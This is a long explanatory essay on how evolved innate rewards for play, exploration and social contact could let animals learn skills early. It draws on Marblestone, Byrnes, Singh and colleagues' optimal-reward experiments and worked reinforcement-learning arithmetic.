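# Evolved Intermediate Rewards: How Innate Rewards for Play, Exploration and Social Bonding Could Train Skills Within One Lifetime

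## The argument for intermediate rewards and the ideas it needs

Evolved intermediate rewards are signals in an animal's brain that reinforce activities such as play, exploration and social contact, which have little immediate benefit but help the animal survive and breed later. A reward signal here is an event inside the learner that makes the behaviour just before it more likely to recur, or less likely if the signal is negative. The idea draws on evolutionary biology and machine learning, and is meant to explain how young animals come to practise skills they will not need for months or years.

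A wolf pup starts wrestling with its littermates within weeks of birth but does not usually breed until it is at least two years old. Wrestling uses energy and occasionally causes an injury. The pup cannot know that adult wolves fight, and wrestling well has not yet brought it any offspring, so something already present in the pup has to keep it wrestling.

Adam Marblestone offers an answer in *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience*, an essay in issue 13 of the magazine Asterisk. He heads the research organisation Convergent Research and once worked on neuroscience at Google DeepMind. He takes much of his answer from Steven Byrnes, a physicist who now works on AI safety. The argument runs as follows.

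1. To survive and breed, an animal needs skills that it has to learn, and it has to start learning them early.
2. Rewards for survival or reproduction would come too late to teach those skills. An animal that waited for them would "already be dead or, at best, abjectly failing to mate".
3. Other events come early enough, and rewarding some of them leads the animal to the skills.

Conclusion: evolution built innate rewards for these intermediate events, and they make it possible to learn useful skills within one lifetime.

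The essay doesn't state the third premise, but the conclusion does not follow without it. Marblestone calls the whole collection of rewards a scaffold. It includes rewards for food, warmth, play, exploration, social bonding, mimicry and attraction to certain mates, along with others that nobody has yet named. He expects the collection to differ by species. Beavers might get a reward for picking up sticks, and birds that depend on their parents for food would have one that helps them learn to follow them.

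Marblestone put the idea in engineering terms in *Adam Marblestone — AI is missing something fundamental about the brain*, a Dwarkesh Podcast episode released on 30 December 2025. Machine learning favours simple training signals, such as the error in predicting the next word. He suspects that evolution put much of its complexity into the training signals, giving different brain areas different signals that switch on at different ages and together form a curriculum.

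### Reinforcement learning in one small example

Reinforcement learning is learning by trial and error which actions bring the most reward over time. Suppose a wolf pup goes through the same short sequence of events many times a day. A littermate bows to invite play, and the pup can approach or lie down. If it approaches, the two circle each other, and the pup can grab or back off. If it grabs, they wrestle, and a circuit in the pup's brain emits a reward signal of 1. Every other outcome yields 0.

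The pup's policy is its rule for choosing an action in each situation. At first, say, it chooses at random, so only one bow in four ends in wrestling. The value of a situation is the total reward the pup can expect from there on, with later rewards counting for less. The discount factor, a number below one, sets how much less. If it is 0.9, a reward one step away is multiplied by 0.9, a reward two steps away by 0.81, and a reward fifty steps away by about 0.005. For a pup that always approaches and always grabs, circling therefore has a value of 1 and the bow 0.9.

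The pup has to learn these values. In temporal-difference learning, a standard method, each step produces an error:

error = reward + 0.9 × (value of the next situation) − (value of the present situation)

The learner then adds a fraction of the error, here half, to the value of the present situation. Every value starts at zero. The first time the pup grabs, the error is 1, so the value of circling rises to 0.5, while the value of the bow stays at zero. On the next run, the bow leads to a situation now worth 0.5, so the error at the bow is 0.45 and its value rises to 0.225, while the value of circling rises to 0.75. If the pup also shifts its policy towards actions that produced positive errors, it comes to approach and grab almost every time, and the values of the bow and circling settle near 0.9 and 1. Passing value back along the chain in this way is one solution to credit assignment,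 the problem of working out which earlier actions deserve credit for a later reward. Some dopamine neurons respond in a way that closely parallels these errors, as Marblestone notes, which is one reason neuroscientists take the framework seriously as an account of brains.

The 1 in the example is a signal in the pup's head, not the littermate or, strictly, the wrestling. Byrnes writes in *Social drives 1* that cheese is not a reward, but eating it will probably trigger reward signals in a mouse's brain if the mouse is hungry. Singh, Lewis and colleagues reach the same view from computer science in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*. Textbook diagrams show reward coming from the learner's environment, which is misleading for an animal unless the "environment" includes the rest of its own body and brain, where all its reward signals originate. The distinction matters for the argument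 because a genome can alter the circuit that responds to cheese but not the cheese itself.

Wrestling and the bow are also rewarding in different ways. The signal for wrestling is an innate reward, since the genome specifies its trigger. The bow has only a learned reward, which it gained by predicting the innate one. Much of the literature calls these primary and secondary rewards. Byrnes avoids "primary reward" because papers often use it for the cheese itself, and instead uses "innate drive" for the circuit that produces the signal. If wrestling stopped setting off the signal, the prediction errors would turn negative and the bow's learned value would fall back towards zero.

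That difference helps to decide between Marblestone's conclusion and an older, simpler theory. The psychologist Clark Hull held that all motivation comes from a few bodily needs, such as hunger, thirst, sex and the avoidance of pain, or from things that an animal has learned to associate with meeting them. On this theory, play and exploration need no special reward, and a pup explores because exploring has led to food. Singh and colleagues review the findings that turned most psychologists against this theory. Hungry rats will, under some conditions, explore an unfamiliar space before they eat, and rats will cross an electrified grid to reach one. Monkeys press a bar for a chance to look out of a window. Children explore so soon after birth that they have had little time to connect exploring with food. The chance to explore also stays rewarding without being paired with food again, whereas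 a learned reward would fade. This is good evidence that the reward for exploring is innate. For play, Singh and colleagues say only that the same origin is likely.

### Two searches, one inside the other

Wrestling sets off a signal because of a second, much slower search that runs across generations, not because of anything the pup learns. Two lines of wolves could have equal learning ability but different rewards, with pups of one line getting their signal of 1 for wrestling and pups of the other getting it for lying in the sun. Both lines learn well, but the second becomes expert at finding sunny spots. Later the adults compete for food and mates. If the wrestlers do better, they leave more pups, which inherit the circuit that rewards wrestling. A mutation might then alter the circuit slightly, perhaps so that the signal stops when the partner yelps, and wolves with the altered circuit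 compete with the rest.

Learning is the inner search, for a good policy under a given reward function, which is the rule that turns events into reward signals. Natural selection is the outer search, for a good reward function as measured by fitness, the number of copies of its genes that an organism leaves. Singh and colleagues formalize this with a fitness function that assigns a single number to the history of a whole lifetime. The best reward function is the one whose learners score highest on average across a range of environments. The learner never receives that number. A pup's only feedback on how well it is behaving is its own reward signals, and it gets thousands of them before it is grown.

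So there are two correct answers to why the pup wrestles. It wrestles because wrestling triggers a reward signal, and wrestling triggers that signal because ancestors with that reward circuit left more descendants.

In artificial learners, a programmer usually sets the reward by hand instead of leaving it to an outer search. *Watch a Brain Learn* (Bhatia and Banerjee, 2026) describes a simulated creature with four neurons whose wiring is set by three numbers. Before each trial the numbers change a little at random, and if the trial goes better than earlier ones, the wiring shifts in the direction of the change. The creature learns to steer towards light because its makers decided that light would count as success, and it cannot change that criterion.

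An animal's reward function is "fixed" in the sense that the inborn machinery that computes the reward signal stays the same within a lifetime. Its output can still vary with hunger and age. In Byrnes's theory, the function also takes input from learned predictors, which he calls Thought Assessors.

Singh and colleagues also conclude from the two searches that rewards for food and rewards for wrestling are both intermediate, with no sharp boundary between them. Eating, like play, is a step toward leaving offspring, though a shorter and more reliable one.

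### Byrnes's learning and steering subsystems

Byrnes hypothesizes that the learner and the reward function sit in different parts of the brain. *Two subsystems*, a chapter of his series *Intro to brain-like-AGI safety* that he last revised in January 2026, divides the brain by whether a part "learns from scratch", meaning that its outputs are random and useless early in life and become useful only through learning. The learning subsystem includes the cortex, hippocampus, striatum, amygdala and cerebellum, and makes up more than 90 per cent of the brain's volume. The steering subsystem is the rest, essentially the hypothalamus and the brainstem. Marblestone divides the brain in nearly the same way but adds contributions from the pallidum, a structure deep in the forebrain, to the steering subsystem.

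The steering subsystem produces reflexes and innate rewards. Byrnes uses it to explain why a human cortex and a squirrel cortex end up with such different skills even though they run vaguely similar learning algorithms. In his deliberately simplified version, the human brainstem rewards high social status and the squirrel brainstem rewards burying nuts in autumn. Similarly, the same learning algorithm can master chess with one reward signal and Go with another.

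Byrnes argues that the earliest vertebrates already had simple versions of both subsystems. The scheme resembles the discredited "triune brain" theory, but Byrnes rejects that theory's claim that a mammalian brain grew in layers on top of a reptilian one.

In *New version of "Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety"* (2026), Byrnes gives a rough map of what other researchers would think of the theory. He expects that computational neuroscientists in the connectionist tradition, such as Randall O'Reilly, would probably agree with most of it. Evolutionary psychologists such as Leda Cosmides, John Tooby and Steven Pinker would probably disagree strongly, because they think the cortex comes with innate modules for particular kinds of thinking. Their objection bears on the first premise of Marblestone's argument, because the more an animal's cortex can do before any learning, the fewer skills are left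 for rewards to teach. In *My AGI safety research* (December 2026), Byrnes still held that the secret of human intelligence is one fairly uniform learning algorithm centred on the cortex. Marblestone is more guarded. He thinks neuroscience supports the theory, partly through the distribution of cell types in the brain, but he describes it as "far from validated in its details", and in conversation with Patel he called it very speculative.

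AI alignment researchers try to make AI systems pursue the goals their designers intend. They care about the scheme because in it natural selection shapes a learner's goals through reward, much as an AI designer might. Byrnes argues that whoever builds a brain-like AI will have to write its reward function without knowing what to write. The neuroscientist Anthony Zador, in The Transmitter's *What AI can learn from hunger* (2026), takes brains as evidence that a small set of wants can have lasting control over a much larger cognitive system.

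### Logic, evidence and conjecture

The argument moves from "reproduction comes too late" to "evolution rewards intermediate things" by inference to the best explanation, so it depends on how weak the other explanations are. One alternative is Hull's, and another is that the genome wires in the finished behaviour. Byrnes gives the example of mice, in which a brainstem circuit that detects birds apparently connects directly to a circuit for running away. Such wiring suits situations where one mistake is fatal, but it suits wrestling less well because the right move depends on an opponent that no genome could describe in advance.

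Animals might also learn without reward, by predicting what they will sense next, and Marblestone thinks the cortex might be a very general prediction engine of this sort. But prediction alone gives an animal no reason to do one thing rather than another. Byrnes illustrates this with MuZero, DeepMind's game-playing program, which would produce random outputs forever if its reward function always returned zero.

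The remaining candidate is foresight, as when a student practises for an exam months away. Byrnes accepts that a knowledgeable learner may seek out new information because it has learned from experience that doing so is useful. A newborn has no such experience, so Byrnes thinks a curiosity drive is needed early in learning and could probably be switched off later.

The claims in the argument, with those it borrows from Byrnes, have different standing:

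| Claim | Standing | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| An animal's first breeding success cannot teach it the skills which that success required | Logical | Nothing; it follows from the order of events |
| A learner that never receives reward acquires no preference among actions through reinforcement | Logical | Nothing; it follows from what reinforcement learning is |
| Animals learn most of the skills in question, and do not inherit them ready-made | Empirical | Full adult skill in animals that never had a chance to practise |
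| Exploration, play and social contact are innately rewarding | Empirical; strong evidence for exploration | Loss of the reward once it no longer predicts food or safety |
| These rewards train skills that matter later | Empirical | Equal adult skill in animals that played or explored far less |
| Selection favoured the rewards because of that training | Empirical, but about the past | A different benefit, such as immediate fitness or group peace, that explains them as well |
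| The cortex learns from scratch under a separate steering subsystem | Conjecture with some support | Specific innate knowledge in the cortex before any learning |
| Thought Assessors tie innate rewards to learned concepts | Conjecture | No such predictors where the theory places them |

Each of these claims could be false without the others being false. Marblestone's argument needs only some inborn source of reward signals, so it would still hold if Byrnes were wrong about the anatomy. It is more vulnerable to doubts about whether the rewarded behavior trains skills. Wrestling could be innately rewarding for wolf pups, and could have been for millions of years, without making any wolf a better fighter.

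## Checking whether survival or offspring could be the reward

In Asterisk, Marblestone gives one reason why survival and reproduction cannot themselves be an animal's reward, which is that they come too late. Lateness is only one of the ways in which an event can fail to teach. Before rewarding an event, a designer can ask four things about it:

1. Does it happen early enough, before the learner needs the skill?
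2. Does it happen often enough for the learner to compare many attempts?
3. Does it follow closely enough on the actions that caused it for the learner to tell which ones mattered?
4. Can the learner detect it?

For a wolf, the candidates compare like this:

| Event | Early? | Often? | Close to its causes? | Detectable? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A bout of play | Within weeks of birth | Many times a day | Seconds | Yes |
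| Staying alive | From birth | Every moment | Yes, but it follows nearly every action alike | Yes |
| Dying | At any age | Once | Sometimes | Not by a learner that can still use it |
| A first litter | At two years or later | Once | Years after the first practice | Yes, at least for the mother |
| Copies of its genes in later generations | Mostly after its death | Builds up slowly | Generations | No |

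### What delay, rarity and a single outcome cost

A discount factor of 0.99 reduces later rewards less than the 0.9 in the wrestling example. Even so, a reward 10,000 steps away keeps only 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ of its weight, or about 2 parts in 10⁴⁴. If a step lasts one second, 10,000 steps take less than three hours, whereas the pup's first litter is at least 63 million seconds, or about two years, away. Even a small reward for a nap or a mouthful of food would outweigh the discounted reward for that litter.

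This calculation doesn't settle much alone, because the discount factor need not be 0.99. With a factor of 0.99999999, a reward two years away would keep about half its weight. But the pup would then face a credit assignment problem, because everything it did in those two years would get nearly equal credit for the litter, and it would have to work out which of 63 million moments had mattered.

Emadi (2026), in *The Critical Horizon*, calculates how hard that problem is for a chain of steps that ends in a pass or a fail, such as a factory line with one inspection at the end. Suppose each later step preserves at most 90 per cent of the statistical difference between a good early step and a bad one. After *k* steps, no more than 0.9ᵏ of the difference remains, and the number of outcomes needed to detect it grows like 1/0.9ᵏ. In Emadi's example, a million outcomes are enough to judge a step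 about 110 steps before the end, or about 32 steps if each step preserves only 70 per cent. At 90 per cent, doubling the number of outcomes adds fewer than seven steps, and with a single outcome the formula gives zero steps.

The signal doesn't decay if different steps always lead to different results, and an intermediate inspection restarts the count of steps. A wolf's life is less predictable, because weather, disease and the movements of prey all come between an early wrestling match and a litter.

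Rare rewards also slow learning. Suppose a task takes ten successive choices, with four possible actions each time, and only one sequence works. There are 4¹⁰, or 1,048,576, sequences, so a learner that acts at random and gets a reward only at the end needs about a million attempts to succeed once. If every right step brings its own reward and the learner keeps what worked, it needs to try about four actions at each step, or about forty in all.

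One outcome can also teach only a limited amount. A yes-or-no result carries at most one bit of information. Picking out one sequence from a million takes about twenty bits, so with one such result per life, even a perfect learner would need about twenty lives. It would usually need far more, because a result carries a full bit only when yes and no are equally likely. If one life in a thousand succeeds, the average is about 0.01 bits. Litter size carries more information than a yes or no, but it is still a single number for two years of behaviour. A pup that plays ten times a day gets about 7,300 results in the same period. The time between rewards also matters in a real brain, according to *Duration between rewards controls the rate of behavioral and dopaminergic learning* (Burke, Taylor and colleagues, 2026).

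### Staying alive and dying

A reward for survival could arrive at every moment of an animal's life, but it would give the pup no reason to prefer wrestling to lying in the sun. Suppose the pup's brain produced a reward of 1 for each step it stayed alive. With a discount factor of 0.9, the value of every situation would settle at 10, the sum of 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 and so on. The prediction error at each step would then be 1 + 0.9 × 10 − 10, which is zero whatever the pup did.

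Only death would produce a large error. The reward and the value of the next situation would both be zero, so the error would be −10, but no working brain would be left to learn from it.

Natural selection still acts on a wolf's death. A wolf killed at one year old leaves no pups, so if its reward circuit helped to get it killed, that circuit becomes slightly rarer. Over many generations, such deaths can produce an inborn fear. A living wolf can learn only from events short of death, such as pain, injury or a narrow escape, and these are already intermediate events.

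### Why an animal cannot detect its own fitness

A mother can see and smell her litter, but her fitness is harder to observe because it depends on what happens to copies of her genes in relatives and later generations. Cosmides and Tooby (1994) argue in *Origins of domain specificity* that many effects of an action on fitness emerge only over generations, so no individual can observe them.

Their best example is helping a relative. Under a rule that the biologist W. D. Hamilton worked out in 1964, a tendency to help can spread if the number of offspring the helper loses is less than the number the relative gains multiplied by their relatedness, which is one half for full siblings. Suppose a wolf would lose two offspring by helping her brother, and he would gain three. Half of three is 1.5, which is less than two, so helping would be a mistake. She could not learn this from anything she sees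 afterwards. Her relatives would not be a reliable guide either, because her brother and mother would both gain from the help, and selection should have made them encourage it.

Selection can act on such effects because they accumulate over millions of individuals and thousands of generations. For example, an animal can be innately wary of snakes without ever seeing another animal die of snakebite.

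Cosmides and Tooby conclude that a human mind with only general-purpose mechanisms could not, even in principle, have evolved. The case for innate rewards doesn't need a claim that strong. One of their reasons is that trial-and-error learning requires a definition of error, and what counts as an error varies. Mating with a brother is an error, for example, and so is failing to help him when the sacrifice is small enough. Innate rewards could provide those definitions while the learning algorithm stayed general. This part of their argument therefore fits Byrnes's theory quite well, although he expects them to reject his view of the cortex.

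Eliezer Yudkowsky makes a historical version of the argument in *Thou Art Godshatter*. Before the twentieth century, nobody had an explicit concept of inclusive genetic fitness, which counts the gene copies that relatives carry. Brains had been learning from rewards for millions of years before human ancestors could reason about distant consequences. A child with such a brain could not foresee that eating fat now would get them through the winter, but the brain could produce a reward signal when the child ate fat.

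Yudkowsky describes a good reward signal as one that correlates with reproduction over a long distance and with behaviour over a short one. An apple eaten in autumn becomes fat, which keeps the animal alive through winter to mate in spring and have young in summer. The animal only has to learn how to get the apple. When human ancestors began to reason, they reasoned about how to get the things that already rewarded them, which is how people came to invent contraception.

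An animal can be rewarded for something it has no concept of. Sugar can set off a reward signal in an animal with no idea of calories, because the animal has taste receptors. Animals have no similar receptors for fitness, and this is a stronger reason than the missing concept why no circuit could reward it directly. Yudkowsky's point about concepts matters more for planning, since a planner has to represent its goal.

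### Whether learned rewards or planning could bridge the gap

The bow gained value by predicting wrestling, but wrestling could gain value by predicting a litter only after the wolf had its first litter, because value passes back along a chain only once the learner has reached the reward. If offspring were the wolf's only reward, every situation would have a value of zero until then, and the wolf would have no learned reason to do any of the things that lead to a litter. *Modeling the Evolution of Motivation* (Batali and Grundy, 1996) makes a related point about learning in general. An animal needs a way to evaluate whether a learned change is good. If it also had to learn that evaluation, it would need another to guide the learning, so at least one has to be innate.

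Hull's drive theory avoids this difficulty, because hunger, thirst and pain operate from early in life. But relieving them is itself an intermediate reward, so the theory doesn't support survival or offspring as the reward. It suggests only that the list of intermediate rewards could be short.

The psychologist Daniel Berlyne, whom Singh and colleagues quote, based his reply to Hull partly on the fact that exploration appears early in life. This argument is weaker for behaviours that start later, because an older animal has had more chances to associate them with food. Each proposed addition to Hull's list therefore needs its own evidence.

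A planner is a more serious counterexample, because it could pursue a distant goal without any reward along the way. Yudkowsky thinks such a creature is possible in principle. An animal that wanted only to reproduce, and knew that starving would prevent it, would eat even if it felt no hunger.

Yudkowsky gives two reasons why evolution did not build a fitness planner. Such a planner would need detailed knowledge of what causes reproductive success, much of which biologists worked out only in the last century, and without that knowledge it "would fall flat on its face". Evolution also changes brains piece by piece, and adding reasoning to the existing rewards was far simpler than replacing them. Neither reason rules out a fitness planner, and Yudkowsky suggests that another billion years of selection might produce one. An engineer who can supply both the goal and the knowledge avoids these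 obstacles, but a newborn animal has no experience to plan with.

### Simulations that reward gene survival

Programmers can reward simulated agents directly for passing on their genes, a reward that animals lack. Abrantes, Abrantes and Oliehoek (2020), in *Mimicking Evolution with Reinforcement Learning*, put agents on a grid where they had to gather food to stay alive, could attack their neighbours, and gave birth once they had stored enough food. At every step, an agent's reward was the number of agents alive, weighted by the share of genes each had in common with it. An agent that died got a final reward for the gene copies it left behind. The program estimated this reward from the prospects of the agent's surviving relatives.

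The agents first learned to feed themselves and to attack every other agent they met, then to reproduce, then to spare their kin. Eventually, old agents past breeding age let younger relatives eat them, which increased the size of the family. Families that learned this way consistently drove out families trained with CMA-ES, a popular evolutionary algorithm, though CMA-ES was not designed for contests between several learners.

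The simulation passes the four checks because of how it was designed. Agents could breed from the age of five steps and lived for at most fifty. With a discount factor of 0.99, a reward fifty steps away would keep 60 per cent of its weight. The program calculated kinship exactly and counted relatives anywhere on the map, although each agent could see only a five-by-five square. It also gave every agent the size of its family and of the whole population. The policy remained in use after an agent died, so the death could still change later behaviour, and training drew on 400 worlds running in parallel. Abrantes and colleagues acknowledge that their reward is "given by God" and possible only in a simulation.

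Even so, Abrantes and colleagues sometimes sped up training by replacing the gene-survival reward with an intermediate one, for the food that an agent and its kin collected. A family that is bad at gathering food takes a while to starve, so the gene-survival reward lags behind the mistakes, while the food reward comes sooner. When the researchers went back to the gene-survival reward with the same large networks, the same four stages appeared, but the families took longer to learn and progressed less evenly. This is the most direct evidence here that a final goal can work as a reward, though a slow one.

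Rosseau, Avalos and Nowé (2025), in *Inclusive Fitness as a Key Step Towards More Advanced Social Behaviors*, tested a narrower case. Their learners played a one-round game in which each player could give up some of its own payoff to give the other a larger benefit. A learner's reward was its own payoff plus the other player's payoff multiplied by their genetic similarity. The learners learned to cooperate when the amount they gave up was less than the benefit times the similarity, as Hamilton's rule predicts.

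Cosmides and Tooby had argued that no general-purpose learner could discover that rule from experience. This result doesn't contradict them, because the simulator calculated the similarity and put it into the reward, and the payoffs were fitness by definition. The discount factor was also zero, so the learner never had to connect an action to a delayed reward. Rosseau and colleagues have proposed a harder test but not yet run it. It would reward gene survival and replication in Neural MMO, a survival game with many agents, where they expect credit assignment to become a problem.

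An exact measure of fitness might not be the best reward even if an animal could have one. In some of Batali and Grundy's simulations, agents evolved internal evaluations of fitness that were fairly accurate but systematically distorted, and the distortions often made their behaviour more adaptive.

### Impossible, or merely slow?

The ten-step chain takes a million attempts because the learner acts at random. *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* (2023) calls such a chain a combination lock. The number of attempts needed grows exponentially with the length of the lock for a learner that acts at random, but only polynomially for one that treats untried actions as promising. In the ten-step chain, a learner that remembers where each action led has at most thirty wrong actions to rule out, so it succeeds by the thirty-first attempt. *Kinematic State Abstraction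 and Provably Efficient Rich-Observation Reinforcement Learning* (2019) tests an algorithm with this kind of strategy on a lock of 100 steps and ten actions, where random search would succeed once in 10¹⁰⁰ attempts.

An animal could use the same strategy only if it could tell when it had made progress and could survive its wrong moves. It would also need an innate drive to try new things, which is very close to the reward for exploration that Marblestone proposes.

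More general results are also mixed. *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* (2025) compares outcome supervision, in which a learner sees only the total reward for a whole attempt, with process supervision, in which it sees a reward for each step. For learning from a fixed record of past attempts, *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) finds that outcome supervision increases the data needed by a factor of the task's length, so a task of 100 steps would need roughly 100 times as much. That holds if the record covers the situations that good behaviour leads to, and a newborn has no such record. The exponential growth in Emadi's result arises because, in those chains, the coverage requirement itself grows exponentially with length.

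*Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Jia and colleagues, 2025) studies learners that must gather their own data. It gives an algorithm that needs a number of attempts proportional to the cube of the task's length, provided that the range of situations different policies lead to is limited. The paper also shows that a short task can be very hard to learn from its final result. In its two-step example, outcome supervision needs exponentially more attempts than process supervision as the number of features that determine the reward grows.

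A distant reward can still work if a learner can repeat a task thousands of times, keep its policy between attempts and observe the result. Rewarding only the end is then slower, sometimes modestly and sometimes hopelessly. A wolf, however, cannot learn from its own death or detect how many copies of its genes survive. Its first litter comes too late to train the skills it needed to get that far, though it might help the wolf raise the second. For those skills the premise is as strong as Marblestone needs, mainly because a wolf has only one life in which to learn them, and less because the reward is delayed.

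## Choosing which intermediate events to reward

Lying in the sun passes the four checks as easily as wrestling does, but rewarding it would only train a wolf to find sunny spots. To choose among the events that pass, the designer has to compare the whole lives of wolves rewarded for each one.

### The optimal reward function

Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, turned that comparison into a definition, and Singh and colleagues developed it further the following year. In slightly simplified notation it reads:

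r\* = arg max (r ∈ R) of mean F(h), where E ∼ P and h ∼ ⟨A(r), E⟩

- A is the learner, including its senses, memory and learning algorithm but not its reward.
- R is the set of reward functions that A could have, and r is one of them.
- E is an environment, and P gives the probability of each environment that such learners might face.
- ⟨A(r), E⟩ means that A lives one whole life in E with r as its reward. The history h is everything it observes and does in that life.
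- F(h) is the fitness score of that life.
- The arg max picks the r with the highest mean score. That r is the optimal reward function, r\*.

To score a candidate reward, a programmer picks an environment at random, has an untrained agent learn there under that reward for one lifetime, and records the agent's fitness at the end of that lifetime. The programmer repeats this until the average fitness is reliable.

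R includes a reward for fitness itself, given as fitness accrues, for example 1 for each birth and 0 otherwise. Because r\* is the best reward in R, it scores at least as high on average as the fitness reward. This is guaranteed only if R contains the fitness reward. A wolf's R doesn't, because no circuit can detect fitness, so a wolf's r\* is the best of the rewards it could have.

Experiments are needed to show whether r\* does strictly better. It can, because F measures fitness over the whole life, including the long early period when the learner is still making mistakes. A reward that shortens that period increases fitness even if it is given for something other than fitness. According to Singh and colleagues, this possible advantage creates selection pressure for intermediate rewards.

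### The boxes experiment

The main experiment uses a 6-by-6 grid divided into four rooms by walls with gaps. Two of the grid's four corners hold a box, which gives six possible layouts, and each learner keeps the same layout for life. The learner can move in four directions, open a box or eat. An opened box stays half-open for one step, and only then can the learner eat the food inside. The box then opens fully and the food escapes. At every later step the box has a 10 per cent chance of closing, and a closed box contains food again. A meal adds one to the learner's fitness and leaves it satiated for one step.

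The learners used Q-learning, a standard method that stores a value for each action in each situation and uses an error much like the one in the wrestling example to correct it. Each candidate reward function assigned a number between −1 and 1 to every combination of hunger and box states, and ignored the learner's location. Singh and colleagues tried 54,000 candidates and reported average fitness over 200 sampled environments.

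They ran two versions. In one, closed boxes contained food throughout a life of 10,000 steps. In the other, a life lasted 20,000 steps and the boxes stayed empty for the first half, so nothing a young learner did could raise its fitness. These were the winning rewards, next to the best rewards that depended only on whether the learner had just eaten:

| Learner's state | Food throughout: best | Food throughout: best fitness-based | Food in second half: best | Food in second half: best fitness-based |
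|---|---|---|---|---|
| Satiated, both boxes open | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Satiated, one box open | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| Hungry, one half-open, one open | 0.2 | −0.005 | −0.01 | −0.01 |
| Hungry, one half-open, one closed | 0.1 | −0.005 | −0.01 | −0.01 |
| Hungry, both open | −0.01 | −0.005 | −0.05 | −0.01 |
| Hungry, one open, one closed | −0.05 | −0.005 | −0.05 | −0.01 |
| Hungry, both closed | −0.02 | −0.005 | −0.05 | −0.01 |

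When food is available throughout, the best reward function gives a reward of 0.1 or 0.2 for the moment when a box is half-open. When food is available only in the second half, it only reduces the penalty at that moment from −0.05 to −0.01. That is enough because the learner compares actions, and opening a box is 0.04 better than doing anything else while hungry.

The small penalties for hunger also make the learner explore. Every action's value starts near zero. A learner that received −0.05 at every step would eventually value the actions it had tried at about −0.05 / (1 − 0.99), or −5, so untried actions would look better. Fitness-based rewards that gave zero for hunger lacked this effect and did far worse.

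By the time food appeared at step 10,000, learners with the best reward function had spent the first half of their lives opening boxes, and their fitness then rose at a nearly constant rate. Learners with the best fitness-based reward function gained fitness slowly at first because they still had to discover that opening a box leads to a meal. The best reward function captured the fact that food comes in boxes, which was true in every layout, while each learner had to find out where its own boxes were.

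The winning learners ran back and forth between the two boxes, whereas learners with the fitness-based reward mostly stayed near one and waited for it to close. Singh and colleagues thought running was better, because an open box takes ten steps to close on average and the trip takes fewer. In *Gradient Ascent Critic Optimization*, Dabney and Barto (2010) calculated a probability of 0.684 that a box would close before the learner could reach the other one, and concluded instead that the best policy was to wait. But their formula and distances give about 0.57. Each learner also keeps the same layout for life, so it can learn a policy for that layout. It could run between boxes five steps apart and wait if they were fifteen steps apart. Either way it has to open boxes, so the main result stands.

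When food was always available in Dabney and Barto's rerun, learners ate 13,374 meals with the best reward from the exhaustive search, 13 per cent more than the 11,847 they ate with a simple handmade reward for eating.

### Getting the size of a reward right

In the boxes experiment, some candidates led their learners to keep both boxes open even more of the time than the winner's learners did. Those learners scored lower because they kept opening boxes instead of eating.

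An earlier experiment by Singh and colleagues measured how narrow the useful range can be. It used the same grid, but with food in one corner and water in another, and the learner could not eat while thirsty. Only eating counted towards fitness. The researchers tried 3,240 reward functions on lives of 75,000 steps. Every function that beat the best fitness-based reward included an extra penalty for being thirsty. The best penalty was 0.04, and only a narrow range around it did better than no penalty. Learners rewarded too strongly for not being thirsty drank so much that they missed meals.

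Besides knowing that water or play matters, a designer therefore has to set the size of each reward relative to all the others. The right size depends on the learner and its world. Singh and colleagues found it by brute force, which soon becomes impractical as the number of events that could trigger a reward grows.

*Evolved Intrinsic Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (Niekum, 2010) replaced exhaustive search with genetic programming, which breeds small computer programs and keeps the ones that score best. On the same food-and-water task, the evolved reward functions beat the best one found by exhaustive search, partly because they could use values between those on the exhaustive search's list. Niekum also gave the reward programs up to four streams of random numbers along with the useful information. This slowed the search only a little, so the evolved programs evidently ignored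 the random numbers.

Engineers can also use gradient methods, which calculate how a small change in each reward value would alter fitness, then adjust all the values together. Dabney and Barto's version took minutes where an exhaustive search took hours, but it cannot start until some learner has scored above zero. *Reward Design via Online Gradient Ascent* (Sorg, Lewis and Singh, 2010) adjusted the reward during the agent's life. A wolf's reward circuits have to work as inherited, so they cannot be adjusted this way.

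### How the gain depends on the learner's limits

In a second experiment, Singh and colleagues gave the learner a different handicap: it planned ahead with a model learned from experience, but as if what it could see at that moment were complete information about its world. The learner was a simulated bird on a 3 by 3 grid divided into three dead-end corridors, with a worm at the end of one of them. The bird could see the worm only when standing on it, and after each meal a new worm appeared in one of the other two corridors.

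The candidate rewards combined two terms, one for eating and one for taking an action that the bird had not taken recently in that place. Over lives of 10,000 steps, birds with the best combination averaged 409 worms, compared with 61 for birds that moved at random and about 1 for birds rewarded only for eating. The best combination weighted unfamiliar actions nearly seven times as heavily as eating. Birds rewarded only for eating got stuck where they had found food before, because their model kept predicting food there. The extra reward led birds with the combined reward to search the corridors in turn.

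The gain of nearly 400 times reflects the bird's defects as much as the reward. Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2010) tested this in *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness* by letting the bird see the worm and varying how many steps ahead it could plan. A bird that could not plan at all acted at random, so no reward helped it. With eight or more steps of planning, the bird could always find a route to the worm, so no extra reward could improve on the reward for eating. The extra reward helped only between those extremes, where it sometimes improved performance as much as two more steps of planning would.

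The right reward also depended on what the learner was bad at. In one world, the bird could not tell two dark squares apart, so it kept walking into the dark room and out again on the same side. The best reward included a penalty for places where the bird's model made bad predictions. Birds with this reward took the long way round and ate about 0.09 worms per step, nearly the maximum, compared with 0.014 for birds rewarded only for eating. The same reward also worked in another world, where a fan blew the bird off course. It scored 0.078, compared with 0.081 for a reward tuned to that world and 0.034 for rewarding only eating. This is a small piece of evidence that rewarding something general can remain useful in places where no ancestor has lived.

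Sorg and colleagues conjecture that a learner with no limits would gain nothing from intermediate rewards. The economists Samuelson and Swinkels, whom Singh and colleagues quote, similarly concluded that if people fully understood how the world works, wanting as many descendants as possible would serve their fitness better than wanting food and sex. Yudkowsky's fitness planner is such a creature. A newborn wolf is at the other end of the range. It knows little and has a short life, but some rewards could still teach it.

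For an engineer, the conjecture means that the best reward function for one learner may be a poor one for its successor. If the successor plans further ahead, the extra reward for unfamiliar actions may no longer help and could draw the successor away from food it can already find.

### Shaping rewards and the bicycle that rode in circles

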